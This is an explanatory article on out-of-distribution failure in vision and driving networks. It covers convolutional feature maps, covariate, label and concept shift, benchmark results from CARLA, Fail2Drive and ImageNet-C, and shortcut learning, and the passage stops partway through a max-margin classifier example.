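# Out-of-distribution failure in vision networks and its diagnosis from pictures of their activations

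## Feature maps and distribution shift

A vision network is a neural network that computes an output, such as the name of an object or a steering angle, from the pixels of an image. These networks often perform well in the environment their training images came from and badly in one with different weather, scenery or cameras. Researchers call this out-of-distribution (OOD) failure. One way to look for its causes is to turn the numbers that a network computes in its first layers into pictures. Engineers sometimes use these pictures to predict how well the network will perform in other environments. Whether these predictions are reliable depends on how the network computes the numbers and on what the failure consists of.

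The end-to-end driving network that Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) trained in their open simulator, CARLA, is a clear example of out-of-distribution failure. The network maps camera images directly to steering, throttle and brake, and it learned by imitating about 14 hours of human driving in one simulated town with 2.9 km of road. On new routes through that town, among moving cars and pedestrians, it reached its destination in 83 per cent of trials and drove onto the sidewalk once every 12.9 km on average. In a second town with different textures and 3D models, it reached its destination in 38 per cent of trials and drove onto the sidewalk every 0.76 km. It strayed into the opposite lane every 1.12 km, compared with every 33.4 km in the first town. Weather absent from the training data reduced the success rate far less, to 82 per cent. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attributed the difference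 to the training data, which covered four kinds of weather but only one town.

Distribution shift has been a problem since the early days of neural steering. *MANIAC* (Jochem, Pomerleau and Thorpe, 1993) describes ALVINN, a network that could steer a vehicle on roads ranging from paved paths to interstate highways, and lists road types absent from its training among the problems still open.

### What a convolutional layer computes

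Most steering networks of this period are convolutional. *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa et al., 2016) describes one from NVIDIA with about 250,000 learned weights. It passes the image through five convolutional layers and then three further layers that produce the steering command.

A convolutional layer consists of filters, and a filter is a small grid of learned weights that the layer slides across its input. Take a greyscale image in which 0 stands for black and 1 for white, a 3×3 filter, and a patch of the image that gets brighter from left to right:

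```
filter            patch
-1   0   +1       0.4   0.6   0.8
-1   0   +1       0.4   0.6   0.8
-1   0   +1       0.4   0.6   0.8
```

The layer multiplies each weight by the pixel under it and adds the nine products: 3 × (−0.4) + 3 × 0 + 3 × 0.8 = 1.2. It then adds the filter's bias, a learned constant (here −0.5), which gives a response of 0.7. Finally, it applies the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which sets negative values to zero and leaves all others unchanged, so the result stays at 0.7. This number is the activation of one unit, which is the filter at one position.

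On a patch of uniform grey the products cancel, the response is −0.5, and the ReLU turns it into 0. A patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right gives −1.7, which also becomes 0. The filter therefore marks vertical edges whose right side is brighter, but only where the two sides differ by more than about 0.17, a third of 0.5. The response depends on this difference and not on overall brightness, so columns of 0.1 and 0.5 yield the same 0.7. Fog reduces the difference, so it can push the response down to zero.

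The layer repeats this sum at every position with the same nine weights and the same bias. On a 200 by 88 pixel image, the CARLA network's input size, a 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time fits in 198 × 86 positions and produces a grid of 17,028 activations, called the filter's feature map. A layer has many filters, and each filter and its feature map form one channel. On a colour image, each filter has separate weights for red, green and blue, 27 instead of nine, so a filter with positive weights for red and negative weights for green responds to the contrast between red and green.

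The next layer takes the whole stack of feature maps as its input. Each of its filters has weights for every channel below, so it can add up the responses of several edge filters at neighbouring positions and respond to a corner or a short curve. The ReLU makes stacking worthwhile, because without it two layers in a row would amount to one larger filter. Activations in deeper layers also depend on larger patches of the image. In NVIDIA's network, the first three layers have 5×5 filters that move two positions at a time, and the last two have 3×3 filters that move one. A unit in the first layer therefore depends on 5×5 pixels of the input, one in the third on 29×29, and one in the fifth on 61×61.

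A 5×5-pixel region can contain a piece of an edge but not a lane or a nearby car, so the early layers (the first one to three) respond mostly to edges and colour contrasts, and later layers respond to larger structures. In one much-studied image classifier, the third layer detects lines, tiny curves and corners, and layers soon after it detect eyes, crude head shapes and boundaries between objects. The network applies the same arithmetic to any image, but training fitted its weights to one particular collection of images.

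### Distribution shift and its kinds

The training distribution, written P_train(x, y), is the range of images x and labels y, with their frequencies, from which the training data come. For a steering network the label is the steering angle that a good driver would choose. The conditions of use have a distribution of their own, P_test(x, y), and a distribution shift is any difference between the two. Let f be the network and ℓ the loss, a number that grows as the output f(x) departs from the label y. The expected error under each distribution is then an average:

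```
err_train = average of ℓ(y, f(x)) over pairs (x, y) from P_train
err_test  = average of ℓ(y, f(x)) over pairs (x, y) from P_test
```

In-distribution performance is a network's error on the training distribution, err_train, which engineers estimate on new data from that distribution. OOD generalisation means keeping err_test close to err_train on the same task.

In-distribution accuracy can be a very poor predictor of out-of-distribution accuracy. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six image classifiers to tell men from women in photographs of faces. When the training set contained only black-haired and blond people, average accuracy was 97.9 per cent on new faces of the same sort and 87.8 per cent on faces with brown or grey hair. When the link between hair colour and gender instead changed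 between training and test, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 28.3 per cent. Guessing would have scored about 50 per cent, so the classifiers had evidently relied on hair colour, whose link to gender held only in training. In-distribution accuracy also failed to rank the networks correctly, since the network with the lowest in-distribution score came second under the changed link.

A driving network can cause distribution shift even on the road where it was trained, because its steering determines the next image. Human drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so a small steering error by the network leads to views that are rare in their recordings, and then to larger errors. To counter this, Bojarski and colleagues added artificially shifted and rotated images, with corrected steering labels, to the training data.

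Statisticians classify distribution shifts by the part of the distribution that changes. The joint distribution factors in two ways, P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y), where P(y|x) is the probability of a label given the image.

Under covariate shift, P(x) changes but P(y|x) stays the same. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. The images are darker, but a given bend in the road still requires the same steering angle.

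Label shift occurs when P(y) changes but P(x|y) stays the same. According to *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety* (2021), it typically matters where the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms. Driving doesn't fit this pattern neatly because the road determines the steering, but engineers create label shifts when they select images by label. Bojarski and colleagues raised the share of curves in their training data "to remove a bias towards driving straight". Label shift affects predictions on unclear images. Suppose a blurred frame fits a straight road and a bend equally well. If 90 per cent of the training frames are straight, the best guess is a 90 per cent chance of a straight road. If engineers balance the two groups, it is 50 per cent.

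Under concept shift, P(y|x) itself changes. An image of an empty, unmarked road calls for driving on the right in Boston and on the left in Singapore. Whether two roads count as the same input, however, depends on what the network receives. In *TerraZero* (2026), a driving policy trained only on maps of US cities scored 0.747 in Singapore on a measure of realism, against 0.748 for a policy whose training included Singapore. It had learned to follow the local lane layout, and when the lanes are part of the input, the same input calls for the same action in both countries. Lane input does not guarantee success, though, as *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, 2026) shows. Its policy, trained by imitation in Boston, also received lanes and road edges, but reached its goal in 42 per cent of Singapore scenarios. Practice in a simulator built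 from Singapore's map raised the figure to over 90 per cent.

Real changes of location mix these kinds of shift. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026), a network trained only on Boston data had a planning error of 0.61 m in Boston and 1.06 to 1.32 m in three Singapore districts. These figures don't separate the effect of new scenery from the effect of driving on the left.

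There is also a gap in the distinction between covariate and concept shift, which *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) makes precise. P_train(y|x) has a definite value only for images that can occur under P_train. If the training data contain no snow, the training distribution does not determine the right steering angle for a snowy image, so the data cannot show whether the relation between image and label has stayed the same. Calling snow a covariate shift therefore relies on the reasonable assumption that the road requires the same steering when it is covered in snow.

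Chen and Xia use optimal transport to pair test inputs with nearby training inputs, then compare the labels within each pair. Optimal transport matches the two distributions while keeping the total distance between pairs as small as possible. They bound the test error by the sum of the training error, a term for the distance between paired inputs, and a term for the difference between their labels. The weight on the distance term depends on how fast the network's output can change with its input. The inputs may be raw images or a layer's activations, so the same reasoning applies inside a network.

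Some distribution shifts do little harm. In *WILDS* (2020), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a classifier on New York street scenes to report which of nine kinds of object, such as buses and traffic lights, were present. Its accuracy was 87.9 per cent in New York and 86.9 per cent in California, though they suspect that harder tasks, such as drawing a box around each object, would show larger losses. A shift that people would hardly notice can do more damage. The steering network in *End to End Vehicle Lateral Control Using a Single Fisheye Camera* (2018) was trained on French roads, coped with new light and weather, and drove successfully in the United States. But its first tests on a real car went poorly because the camera was calibrated differently from the one on the training car. Robustness therefore has to be defined as a small loss of performance under a specific shift, since this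 network tolerated a change of country but not a change in camera calibration.

### Overfitting, OOD detection and adversarial changes

Overfitting is a gap between the training images themselves and new images from the same distribution. Write err_sample for the average loss on the images used in training. Then

```
err_test − err_sample = (err_train − err_sample) + (err_test − err_train)
```

The first bracket is overfitting and the second is the OOD gap. More data of the same kind shrinks overfitting but may leave the OOD gap unchanged. In the CARLA experiment, the tests in the training town used different start and goal points from those in training, so the 83 per cent already includes any loss from overfitting to particular routes, and the fall to 38 per cent is the OOD gap.

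In practice, applying the algebra requires deciding what the training distribution is. Poh, Rösch and Stiller (2026), in *Don't Test Where You Trained*, found that 89.6 per cent of the test scenes in NAVSIMv1, a standard driving benchmark, lie within 4 m of a training scene. They trained the same planners on the original split and on a split with training and test scenes in separate areas, then compared the two versions on identical scenes. For the planner DiffusionDrive, the version trained on the original split scored 6.9 points higher at places that one of its training drives had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points higher elsewhere. This advantage is in-distribution performance if the training distribution is defined as "drives on these streets", but overfitting to locations if it is defined as "drives in cities".

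OOD detection is the separate task of deciding whether an input comes from a distribution other than the training distribution. A driving system can flag fog reliably and still steer off the road in it, or steer well through fog that it fails to flag. If an input belongs to a class for which the network has no label, the network cannot classify it correctly, so the most it can do is detect that the input is OOD.

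Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that the usual detectors do not identify whether an input is out of distribution. They measure either the uncertainty of a classifier's output or the distance of its internal activations from those of training images, and an unfamiliar input can produce a confident output and ordinary activations. Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to use its activations to pick out images of dogs. They scored 0.537, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because the training had never required features that separate dogs from cats.

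Adversarial robustness concerns changes chosen to make a network fail. It depends on the worst loss over all permitted changes to an image, whereas err_test averages over conditions as they occur, so a network can have a low average error and still have a very high loss in the worst case. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) includes a scenario near the border between adversarial changes and ordinary distribution shift. A large wall blocks a simulated road, and in four cases out of five it carries a full-size picture of a road. All the models in the paper's closer analysis fell from a score of around 100 to 0. Deception explains part of this, since one model planned its path along the pictured road. But the models also scored 0 when the wall had no picture, and a model with a laser range sensor, which a printed road should not affect, hit the wall too. The scenario seems to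 combine an adversarial change of appearance with an ordinary shift, an obstacle of a kind that the training data lacked.

### Is rain a shift if 2 per cent of the training images were rainy?

If rainy images make up 2 per cent of P_train, a car that meets the same sort of rain 2 per cent of the time, on the same roads, works under no distribution shift. The distribution shifts when the proportion of rain changes. Koh and colleagues write the distributions in training and in use as mixtures of domains, here dry and rainy, whose weights may differ. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network errs on 1 per cent of dry images and 20 per cent of rainy ones. With 2 per cent rain its expected error is 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 20 = 1.38 per cent. In a city with 30 per cent rain it is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 20 = 6.7 per cent, and during a week of constant rain it is 20 per cent. The network responds to each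 image exactly as before. It was always weak in rain, but the low average error hid this when rain was rare.

Koh and colleagues call such a change of proportions subpopulation shift, and use the term domain generalisation when the test domains are missing from the training data. They acknowledge that a domain present in training "at a very low frequency" fits neither category cleanly. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a similar distinction in *Change is Hard*. They call it attribute imbalance when an attribute such as rain is much rarer in training than others, and attribute generalisation when its training probability is zero. Engineers can give rare rainy images more weight in training only if the training data contain some. Yang and colleagues trained more than 10,000 models with 20 algorithms and found that existing methods helped against some of these types of shift and not others.

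Whether rain that makes up 2 per cent of the training data counts as in-distribution depends on how finely one divides rain. Two per cent of the 72 hours that Bojarski and colleagues recorded would be under an hour and a half, which might include plenty of drizzle but no downpour at night. The CARLA experiment included a mild case of this problem, a new combination of familiar conditions. Its training weather included daytime rain and clear sunsets, and its test weather included soft rain at sunset. The success rate in the new weather was within a percentage point of the rate in the training weather, though this was in a simulator, where rain is a rendering effect and the camera lens stays dry.

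## How much performance is lost in new weather and new places

The loss under a distribution shift is the difference between a network's score in training conditions, called the in-distribution baseline, and its score in the new conditions. This difference measures the effect of the shift only if the task stays the same and one thing changes. The baseline matters as much as the new score, because a network that already drives badly in training conditions can show only a small loss in a new town.

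### Towns and weathers in CARLA

In 2017 Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared three driving systems: the imitation-learning network, a modular pipeline, and a network trained by reinforcement learning. In the modular pipeline, a network labels each pixel as road, sidewalk, lane marking, moving object or other, and hand-written rules then plan the path. The reinforcement-learning network learned by trial and error over the equivalent of 12 days of driving, with a reward for progress towards the goal without collisions.

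All three learned in the first town in the same four weathers. The two test weathers were a cloudy day and soft rain at sunset. A trial succeeded if the car reached its goal in the time that the best route takes at 10 km/h, even if it hit something on the way. On the hardest task, routes through traffic, the success rates in per cent were:

| Driver | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
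|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular pipeline | 77 | 89 | 24 | 44 |
| Imitation learning | 83 | 82 | 38 | 42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The imitation-learning network's performance fell by one percentage point in new weather and by 45 in the new town. The reinforcement learner's results are almost useless for measuring the effect of the shift, because it scored only 7 per cent before the shift.

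The modular pipeline did better in the unseen weathers than in the ones it had trained on. Dosovitskiy and colleagues attribute this to the choice of weathers, which happened to suit its perception network. Unseen weather can therefore be easier than training weather, and a one-point loss could be a larger loss from novelty partly offset by slightly easier conditions. The imitation-learning network's four-point gain when both town and weather were new is too small to mean much with so few test drives.

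The second town has different textures, 3D models and streets from the first, and its routes through traffic were shorter, averaging 360 m against 770 m. Shorter routes offer fewer chances to fail, so the 45-point drop may understate the loss. The loss also depended on the manoeuvre. On straight, empty streets the imitation-learning network succeeded in 95 per cent of trials in the first town and 97 per cent in the second, but on routes with a single turn its success rate fell from 89 to 59 per cent.

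If the network coped with new weather because it had trained in four weathers, a network trained in one should fail in others. *Modular Vehicle Control for Transferring Semantic Information Between Weather Conditions Using GANs* (Wenzel, Khan and colleagues, 2018) includes that comparison. It tested steering networks in the CARLA simulator on turning a corner, at fixed throttle and without traffic, in each of the simulator's 15 weathers. The network trained only in the default weather completed every turn in that weather, but it averaged 22 per cent of turns over all 15 and failed every turn in seven of them. The network trained in all 15 averaged 96 per cent. The percentages seem to be based on eight turns per weather, so the figure for any one weather is rough, but the gap between the averages is far too large to be chance.

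One of their networks trained in three strengths of rain at noon, a clear sunset and a cloudy sunset, and it averaged 85 per cent. It had seen rain and sunsets in training, but never rain at sunset. In soft rain at sunset it completed 88 per cent of turns, which agrees with the 2017 result for the same weather. It completed 50 per cent in medium rain at sunset and 25 per cent in hard rain at sunset.

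Wenzel and colleagues also traced the loss to the perception half of their system. They split the task between a perception network, which compresses the image to 64 numbers, and a control network, which turns those numbers into a steering angle. Trained in the default weather alone, the pair averaged 56 per cent. They then left the control network unchanged and trained a new perception network on default-weather images that another network had converted to look like ten other weathers. For each converted image, the new perception network had to produce the same 64 numbers that the old one gave for the original. The average rose to 96 per cent, as good as training with steering labels from all 15 weathers. The control network could evidently steer in rain once it received the right numbers. The method still needed pictures of the other weathers, but no steering labels for them.

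Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the two-town design with a stricter test. Behaviour cloning is another name for imitation learning from recorded driving. Their benchmark, NoCrash, counts a trial as a failure as soon as the car has a serious collision, and has three levels of traffic. A deeper network, trained on 10 hours of driving in the first town, had these success rates in per cent:

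| Traffic | Training conditions | New weather | New town | New town and weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97 | 96 | 66 | 90 |
| Regular | 83 | 77 | 49 | 56 |
| Dense | 42 | 47 | 23 | 24 |

New weather again lowered performance by at most six points, while the new town lowered it by 19 to 34 points. Dense traffic lowered it more than either, even in the training town. When the new town was empty, performance was also much higher in the new weathers than in the training weathers (90 against 66 per cent), which again suggests that the two sets of weather differ in difficulty.

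More driving data from the same town did not close the gap. When the data grew from 10 to 100 hours, the network's success rate on empty streets was practically unchanged in training conditions, at 96 per cent, but fell from 91 to 55 per cent when both town and weather were new. In the new town and weather, 42 per cent of the drives with 100 hours of data ran out of time. Codevilla and colleagues found that, as the data grew, the car more often stopped and never started again. The extra data taught it to obey traffic lights more often in training conditions, where it crossed 27 per cent of them on red, but it crossed 78 per cent on red in the new town and weather.

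Codevilla and colleagues trained the same driving network 12 times on the same data, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the images. They estimated that the success rate in dense traffic could vary by up to 42 per cent between runs. When part of the network started from weights already trained on photographs, the estimate fell from 23 to 4 per cent on empty streets, but only from 42 to 38 per cent in dense traffic. A drop in performance measured on a single trained network therefore reflects both the shift and random variation between training runs.

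### Paired routes in Fail2Drive

Testing a driving model in a new town changes too many things at once to show which one hurt its performance. In Fail2Drive, Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore built 100 pairs of short routes, averaging 219 m, in a newer and much larger CARLA town. The two routes in each pair share a location, road and traffic. One contains a situation from the standard simulator or an ordinary stretch of road, and the other adds a change that the standard simulator lacks. The 17 new scenario classes include parked cars at odd angles, animals crossing in place of pedestrians, stop signs with snow or stickers on them, and a leading car that brakes without brake lights.

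Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned driving models three times each, with a rule-based expert as a control. The table gives success rates in per cent for the expert and the four models that drove reliably on the familiar routes.

| Driver | What it receives | Familiar routes | Changed routes | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimLingo | One camera | 79.3 | 55.0 | 30.6 |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and laser range sensor | 78.5 | 61.1 | 22.2 |
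| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 70.7 | 56.7 | 19.8 |
| PlanT 2.0 | Object data from the simulator | 85.0 | 58.0 | 31.8 |
| Rule-based expert | Simulator data | 97.0 | 95.3 | 1.8 |

Across all seven models, the success rate fell by an average of 22.8 per cent in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. The three models missing from the table lost only 6 to 9 points, but they had succeeded on just 36 to 52 per cent of the familiar routes, so their small losses don't show that they are robust.

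The expert's score shows that the changed routes are solvable, but they may still be harder to see. The expert reads object positions from the simulator, and Gerstenecker and colleagues had extended its rules to cover the new scenarios. PlanT 2.0 also reads object data from the simulator, yet it had the largest relative loss. Image processing can't explain that loss, so at least part of the failure in this benchmark lies in deciding what to do. In one test, TransFuser++ likewise detected a vehicle blocking the road and drove into it at full speed.

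The loss varied greatly with the type of change. On a score that combines success with driving quality, the four models in the table lost an average of 54 per cent when they had to do something rare in their training data, such as waiting behind a complete roadblock. The average loss was 34 per cent when they had to steer around unfamiliar obstacles, 7 per cent when they had to brake for unfamiliar objects, and about 4 per cent when a new object, such as a construction site beside the road, required no reaction.

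Some pairs differ in more than appearance. Each roadblock route is paired with the same road left empty, so the measured loss also includes the difficulty of a harder task. When the roadblock is a wall printed with a road, for example, the car should stop and wait 60 seconds until the simulator removes the wall, while on the partner route it only has to drive on. A car parked at an odd angle is paired with a normally parked car, so that comparison better isolates the effect of appearance.

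### Image classifiers and artificial corruption

Researchers can build exact pairs more easily for image classifiers, because they can corrupt a photograph by computer and keep the original. Hendrycks and Dietterich did this in 2019 with ImageNet-C. They applied artificial corruptions, at five levels of severity, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. *BIRD* (2025) describes the corruptions as imitating noise, blur, digital effects, and weather such as snow, frost and fog.

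The usual summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Let E(c, s) be a model's error rate under corruption c at severity s. Then

```
CE_c = (sum of E_model(c, s) over s) / (sum of E_ref(c, s) over s)
mCE  = average of CE_c over all corruption types c
```

where E_ref is the error rate of a fixed reference model. An mCE of 100 per cent means as many errors as the reference, and lower is better. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) applies the same formula to models that answer questions about images, with 49 types of corruption. The best model on one of its two question sets, Qwen3-VL-30B, made 62.9 per cent of the reference model's errors, and the best on the other, InternVL3.5-14B, 85 per cent.

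The mCE does not measure how much performance a model loses to the shift. In an invented example, one classifier errs on 10 per cent of clean images and 30 per cent of foggy ones, and another errs on 25 and 35 per cent. The first has the better CE for fog, even though fog raised its error by 20 points and the second's by only 10. Real models showed this pattern in *VLM-RobustBench*, where those with high accuracy on clean images tended to have a low mCE regardless of how much they degraded.

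Recent models do well on ImageNet-C. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its large vision model, trained on images without labels, was the most robust on ImageNet-C of the models compared. But Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that high scores on this benchmark are no longer evidence of OOD generalisation. Most strong models now learn from hundreds of millions of web images, such as those in LAION-400M, which already include noisy, blurred, foggy and heavily compressed pictures. ImageNet-C is therefore probably not out of distribution for these models, though it is for a network trained on clean ImageNet photographs.

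Their replacement uses six distortions that rarely occur online. One rebuilds the image as a mosaic of small photographs, and another redraws it in bent vertical lines. The other four cover it with geometric shapes, cover it with stickers, shift strips of it sideways, or brighten and darken it in a checkerboard pattern. The task has 16 classes, so random guessing scores about 6 per cent. Li and colleagues tested 58 vision models, two general-purpose chat models and 19 people, who saw each image for 2.5 seconds.

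The best model, a large network called EVA-G, classified 67.5 per cent of the distorted images correctly. The best person scored 55.2 per cent and the average person 47.0. The chat models GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, scored 54.1 and 50.2 per cent. A ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, scored 19.9 per cent after training on ImageNet alone. It trailed the second-best model, EVA02-L, by about 9 points on clean ImageNet photographs and by 47 points on the distorted images.

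The models' advantage over people came mostly from stickers, shapes and checkerboards, while the best person beat every model on mosaics. At the strongest level, stickers or shapes covered more than 90 per cent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models relied on bits of background still visible. Answers reached this way count as correct in this test, but relying on the background can mislead a classifier elsewhere.

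A model's performance on one set of corruptions only partly predicts its performance on another. Among 40 models with at least 60 per cent accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rankings on the two benchmarks had a correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.66, so roughly one pair of models in six changed order.

### Does web-scale training bring robustness?

Li and colleagues took a large model that had learned from web data and trained it further on about 336,000 images with the six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 per cent on vertical lines and from 45.2 to 80.6 per cent on mosaics, but barely changed on clean images. Exposure to the test conditions can thus raise a model's accuracy by 35 to 42 points without making it better at handling new conditions. Researchers disagree about how much of the success of web-trained models comes from such exposure, and two experiments with CLIP seem to give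 opposite answers. CLIP, first released by OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions and can then classify pictures without further training.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) found that LAION-400M, a collection of web images used to train CLIP, contains near duplicates of 3.1 per cent of the drawings in the ImageNet-Sketch test set, compared with 0.04 per cent for ImageNet's training images. They removed every web image that was more similar to a test sketch than any ImageNet training image was, about 8 million out of 200 million, and trained CLIP again from scratch. Its accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2 to 44.8 per cent. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to reach about 14 per cent. The researchers concluded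 that near copies of the test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage.

A year later, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues reported in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) that the earlier filter had left at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar images in the training data. This time they tried to remove all of them. They labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained a classifier to tell photographs from renditions, and set it so that 98 per cent of the images it accepted as photographs were photographs. This left 57 million images. CLIP trained on them classified 17.8 per cent of renditions correctly, compared with 39.6 per cent for CLIP trained on 57 million images drawn at random from the web. On photographs it did slightly better, at 39.7 per cent compared with 37.0. When the researchers replaced 13 million of the photographs with renditions,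 accuracy on renditions rose to 40.8 per cent.

The 2024 paper presents its result as a direct challenge to the 2023 one, but the measurements are compatible. The 2023 experiment removed sketches that looked like the test sketches and left sketches of other things, while the 2024 experiment removed sketches as a category. Together they suggest that CLIP needs to have seen drawings to recognise drawings, but not ones that closely resemble the test images. The 2023 paper had already raised the possibility that a model could combine sketches of cats with photographs of dogs to recognise a sketch of a dog.

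The driving results fit the same pattern, since a network trained in several weathers handled some new ones and a network trained in one weather did not. The parallel is only suggestive, because the CLIP experiments changed the style of pictures, not the weather. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues expect other kinds of shift to behave similarly but did not test any. The LAION-C results also suggest that exposure doesn't explain everything, because the best models did well on distortions they had probably never seen.

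### Reduced visibility on public roads

On public roads, nobody can compare a drive in fog with an identical drive in clear air, and the evidence comes largely from crashes. In October 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration opened a preliminary evaluation of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's camera-based driver-assistance system, in an estimated 2.4 million cars. This is the first formal stage of a defect investigation, after which the agency can close the case or begin an engineering analysis, which may lead to a recall.

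The regulator cited four crashes in which a Tesla with the system switched on had entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. In one, the car struck and killed a pedestrian. The investigation was to assess whether the system can detect reduced visibility and respond appropriately, which is partly a question of OOD detection. Four crashes are enough to justify an investigation, but measuring the loss in performance would require the distance the cars drove in poor visibility with the system on, and their crash rate on similar roads in clear weather.

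## Cues that hold only in the training environment

A shortcut cue is an image property that predicts the label in training but not under the shift. The driving network in the CARLA experiment trained in a single town, so any property of that town that correlated with the correct steering angle did so throughout training. If trees lined the outside of the bends, their position would have been as good a guide to steering as the lane lines, but in a town with different planting it would be useless or misleading.

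### What counts as a shortcut

In the best-known example, from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020), classifiers recognise cows on pasture but not on a beach, because most cows in the training photographs stand on grass. A classifier that detects grass gets the training images right, and also new images from the training distribution, so its in-distribution performance does not reveal the problem.

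"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" gives a toy example in which stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left of the training images, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small fully connected network, which has separate weights for each pixel, learned the positions instead of the shapes. It did very well on new images with the same layout but did no better than chance when the positions changed. Shape, position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all separated the training images, and nothing in those images showed that shape was the intended cue. A convolutional network could not have taken this shortcut, because it applies the same filters at every position. The cues a network learns therefore depend on its architecture as well as its data.

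*Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) contains an exact definition. It splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and requires two things of them:

```
in training:  the spurious part and y are dependent, given the core part
in use:       the spurious part and y are independent, given the core part
```

"Given the core part" means comparing only images with the same core part, such as all images in which the lane lines curve by the same amount. If the trees help predict the steering angle among these images in training but not in use, they are a shortcut cue. A cue is therefore a shortcut only relative to a pair of distributions. The definition leaves out cues whose relation to the label reverses, which matter in practice and should count as shortcuts too. For example, if the trees stand on the inside of the bends in the new town, they still carry information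 about the steering angle, but it is the opposite of what the network learned.

Shortcuts have no agreed formal definition, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), which adds the condition that the cue must be easy to learn. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines spurious correlations relative to the task and distinguishes them by origin. Some exist in the world, such as the tendency of waterbirds to appear in front of water. Others come from how people collected the data, as when a signature appears only on the pictures of one class. A larger sample of the world would weaken the link with the signature but not the link with the water.

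### Why ordinary training selects the shortcut

Suppose a classifier has to tell right bends (y = +1) from left bends (y = −1), which are equally common. The lane cue x1 measures how the lane lines in the image curve, and the tree cue x2 measures which side has denser trees. Given y, the cues are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, with means y for the lane cue and 2y for the tree cue. The lane lines in this invented town are worn, so the trees are the clearer cue.

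For a normal cue with variance 1 and mean +m or −m, the logarithm of the ratio of the two densities is [(x + m)² − (x − m)²]/2 = 2mx. The two cues are independent given y, so their contributions add up:

```
log [ P(y = +1 | x1, x2) / P(y = −1 | x1, x2) ] = 2·x1 + 4·x2
```

The best rule is therefore to answer "right" when x1 + 2·x2 is positive. This sum has mean 5y and variance 1² + 2² = 5, so the rule's accuracy is Φ(5/√5) = 98.7 per cent, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If the tree cue has mean 0 in another town, the sum has mean y and the same variance, and accuracy falls to Φ(1/√5) = 67.3 per cent. If the tree cue reverses and has mean −2y, the sum has mean −3y, and accuracy is Φ(−3/√5) = 9.0 per cent.

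A rule that uses the lane cue alone scores Φ(1) = 84.1 per cent in all three towns. More generally, a rule with weight 1 on the lane cue and w on the tree cue scores Φ((1 + mw)/√(1 + w²)), where m is 2, 0 or −2. The table gives its accuracy in per cent:

| Weight on the tree cue | Training town | Trees uninformative | Trees reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84.1 | 84.1 | 84.1 |
| 0.5 | 96.3 | 81.4 | 50.0 |
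| 1 | 98.3 | 76.0 | 24.0 |
| 2 | 98.7 | 67.3 | 9.0 |

Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the training distribution, where the lane-only rule makes about twelve times as many errors as the best rule. Training therefore penalises the only rule in the table that is robust to both changes. More data from the same town would not help, because the 1 to 2 weighting is the optimum for that town and not an accident of a small sample.

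The classifier's confidence does not reveal the error either. In the town with reversed trees, a typical right bend has x1 = 1 and x2 = −2. The log ratio is 2 − 8 = −6, so the classifier assigns a probability of 99.8 per cent to a left bend.

### When a reliable cue would have been enough

The lane cue in this example is noisy, so the trees supply information that the lane lines lack. Networks often use a cue like the trees even when the other cue settles every case, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) showed in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They divided images of handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and transformed them so that a linear classifier could separate the classes perfectly without any other cue. They then attached one extra number to each image, a stand-in for background colour, that agreed with the class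 more often than not in training and always disagreed in the test. The stronger the agreement in training, the lower the test accuracy. They traced the failure to two mechanisms, which they call geometric and statistical skew.

Geometric skew concerns how hard the images are in each group. If most cows in the training set stand on grass (the majority) and a few on sand (the minority), the majority will include some very difficult images, while the minority probably won't. This matters because, when a line can separate the classes, gradient descent with the usual losses drifts towards the max-margin classifier, which has the smallest weights that still give every training image a score of at least 1 in favour of its correct class.

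A small example shows the effect. Let a be the weight on a perfectly reliable cue and b the weight on a shortcut cue that equals +1 or −1. Suppose that the reliable cue has size 1 in the hardest majority images, where the shortcut cue agrees with the label, and size 3 in the hardest minority images, where it disagrees. The classifier must then satisfy

```
majority:   a + b ≥ 1
minority:  3a − b ≥ 1
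```

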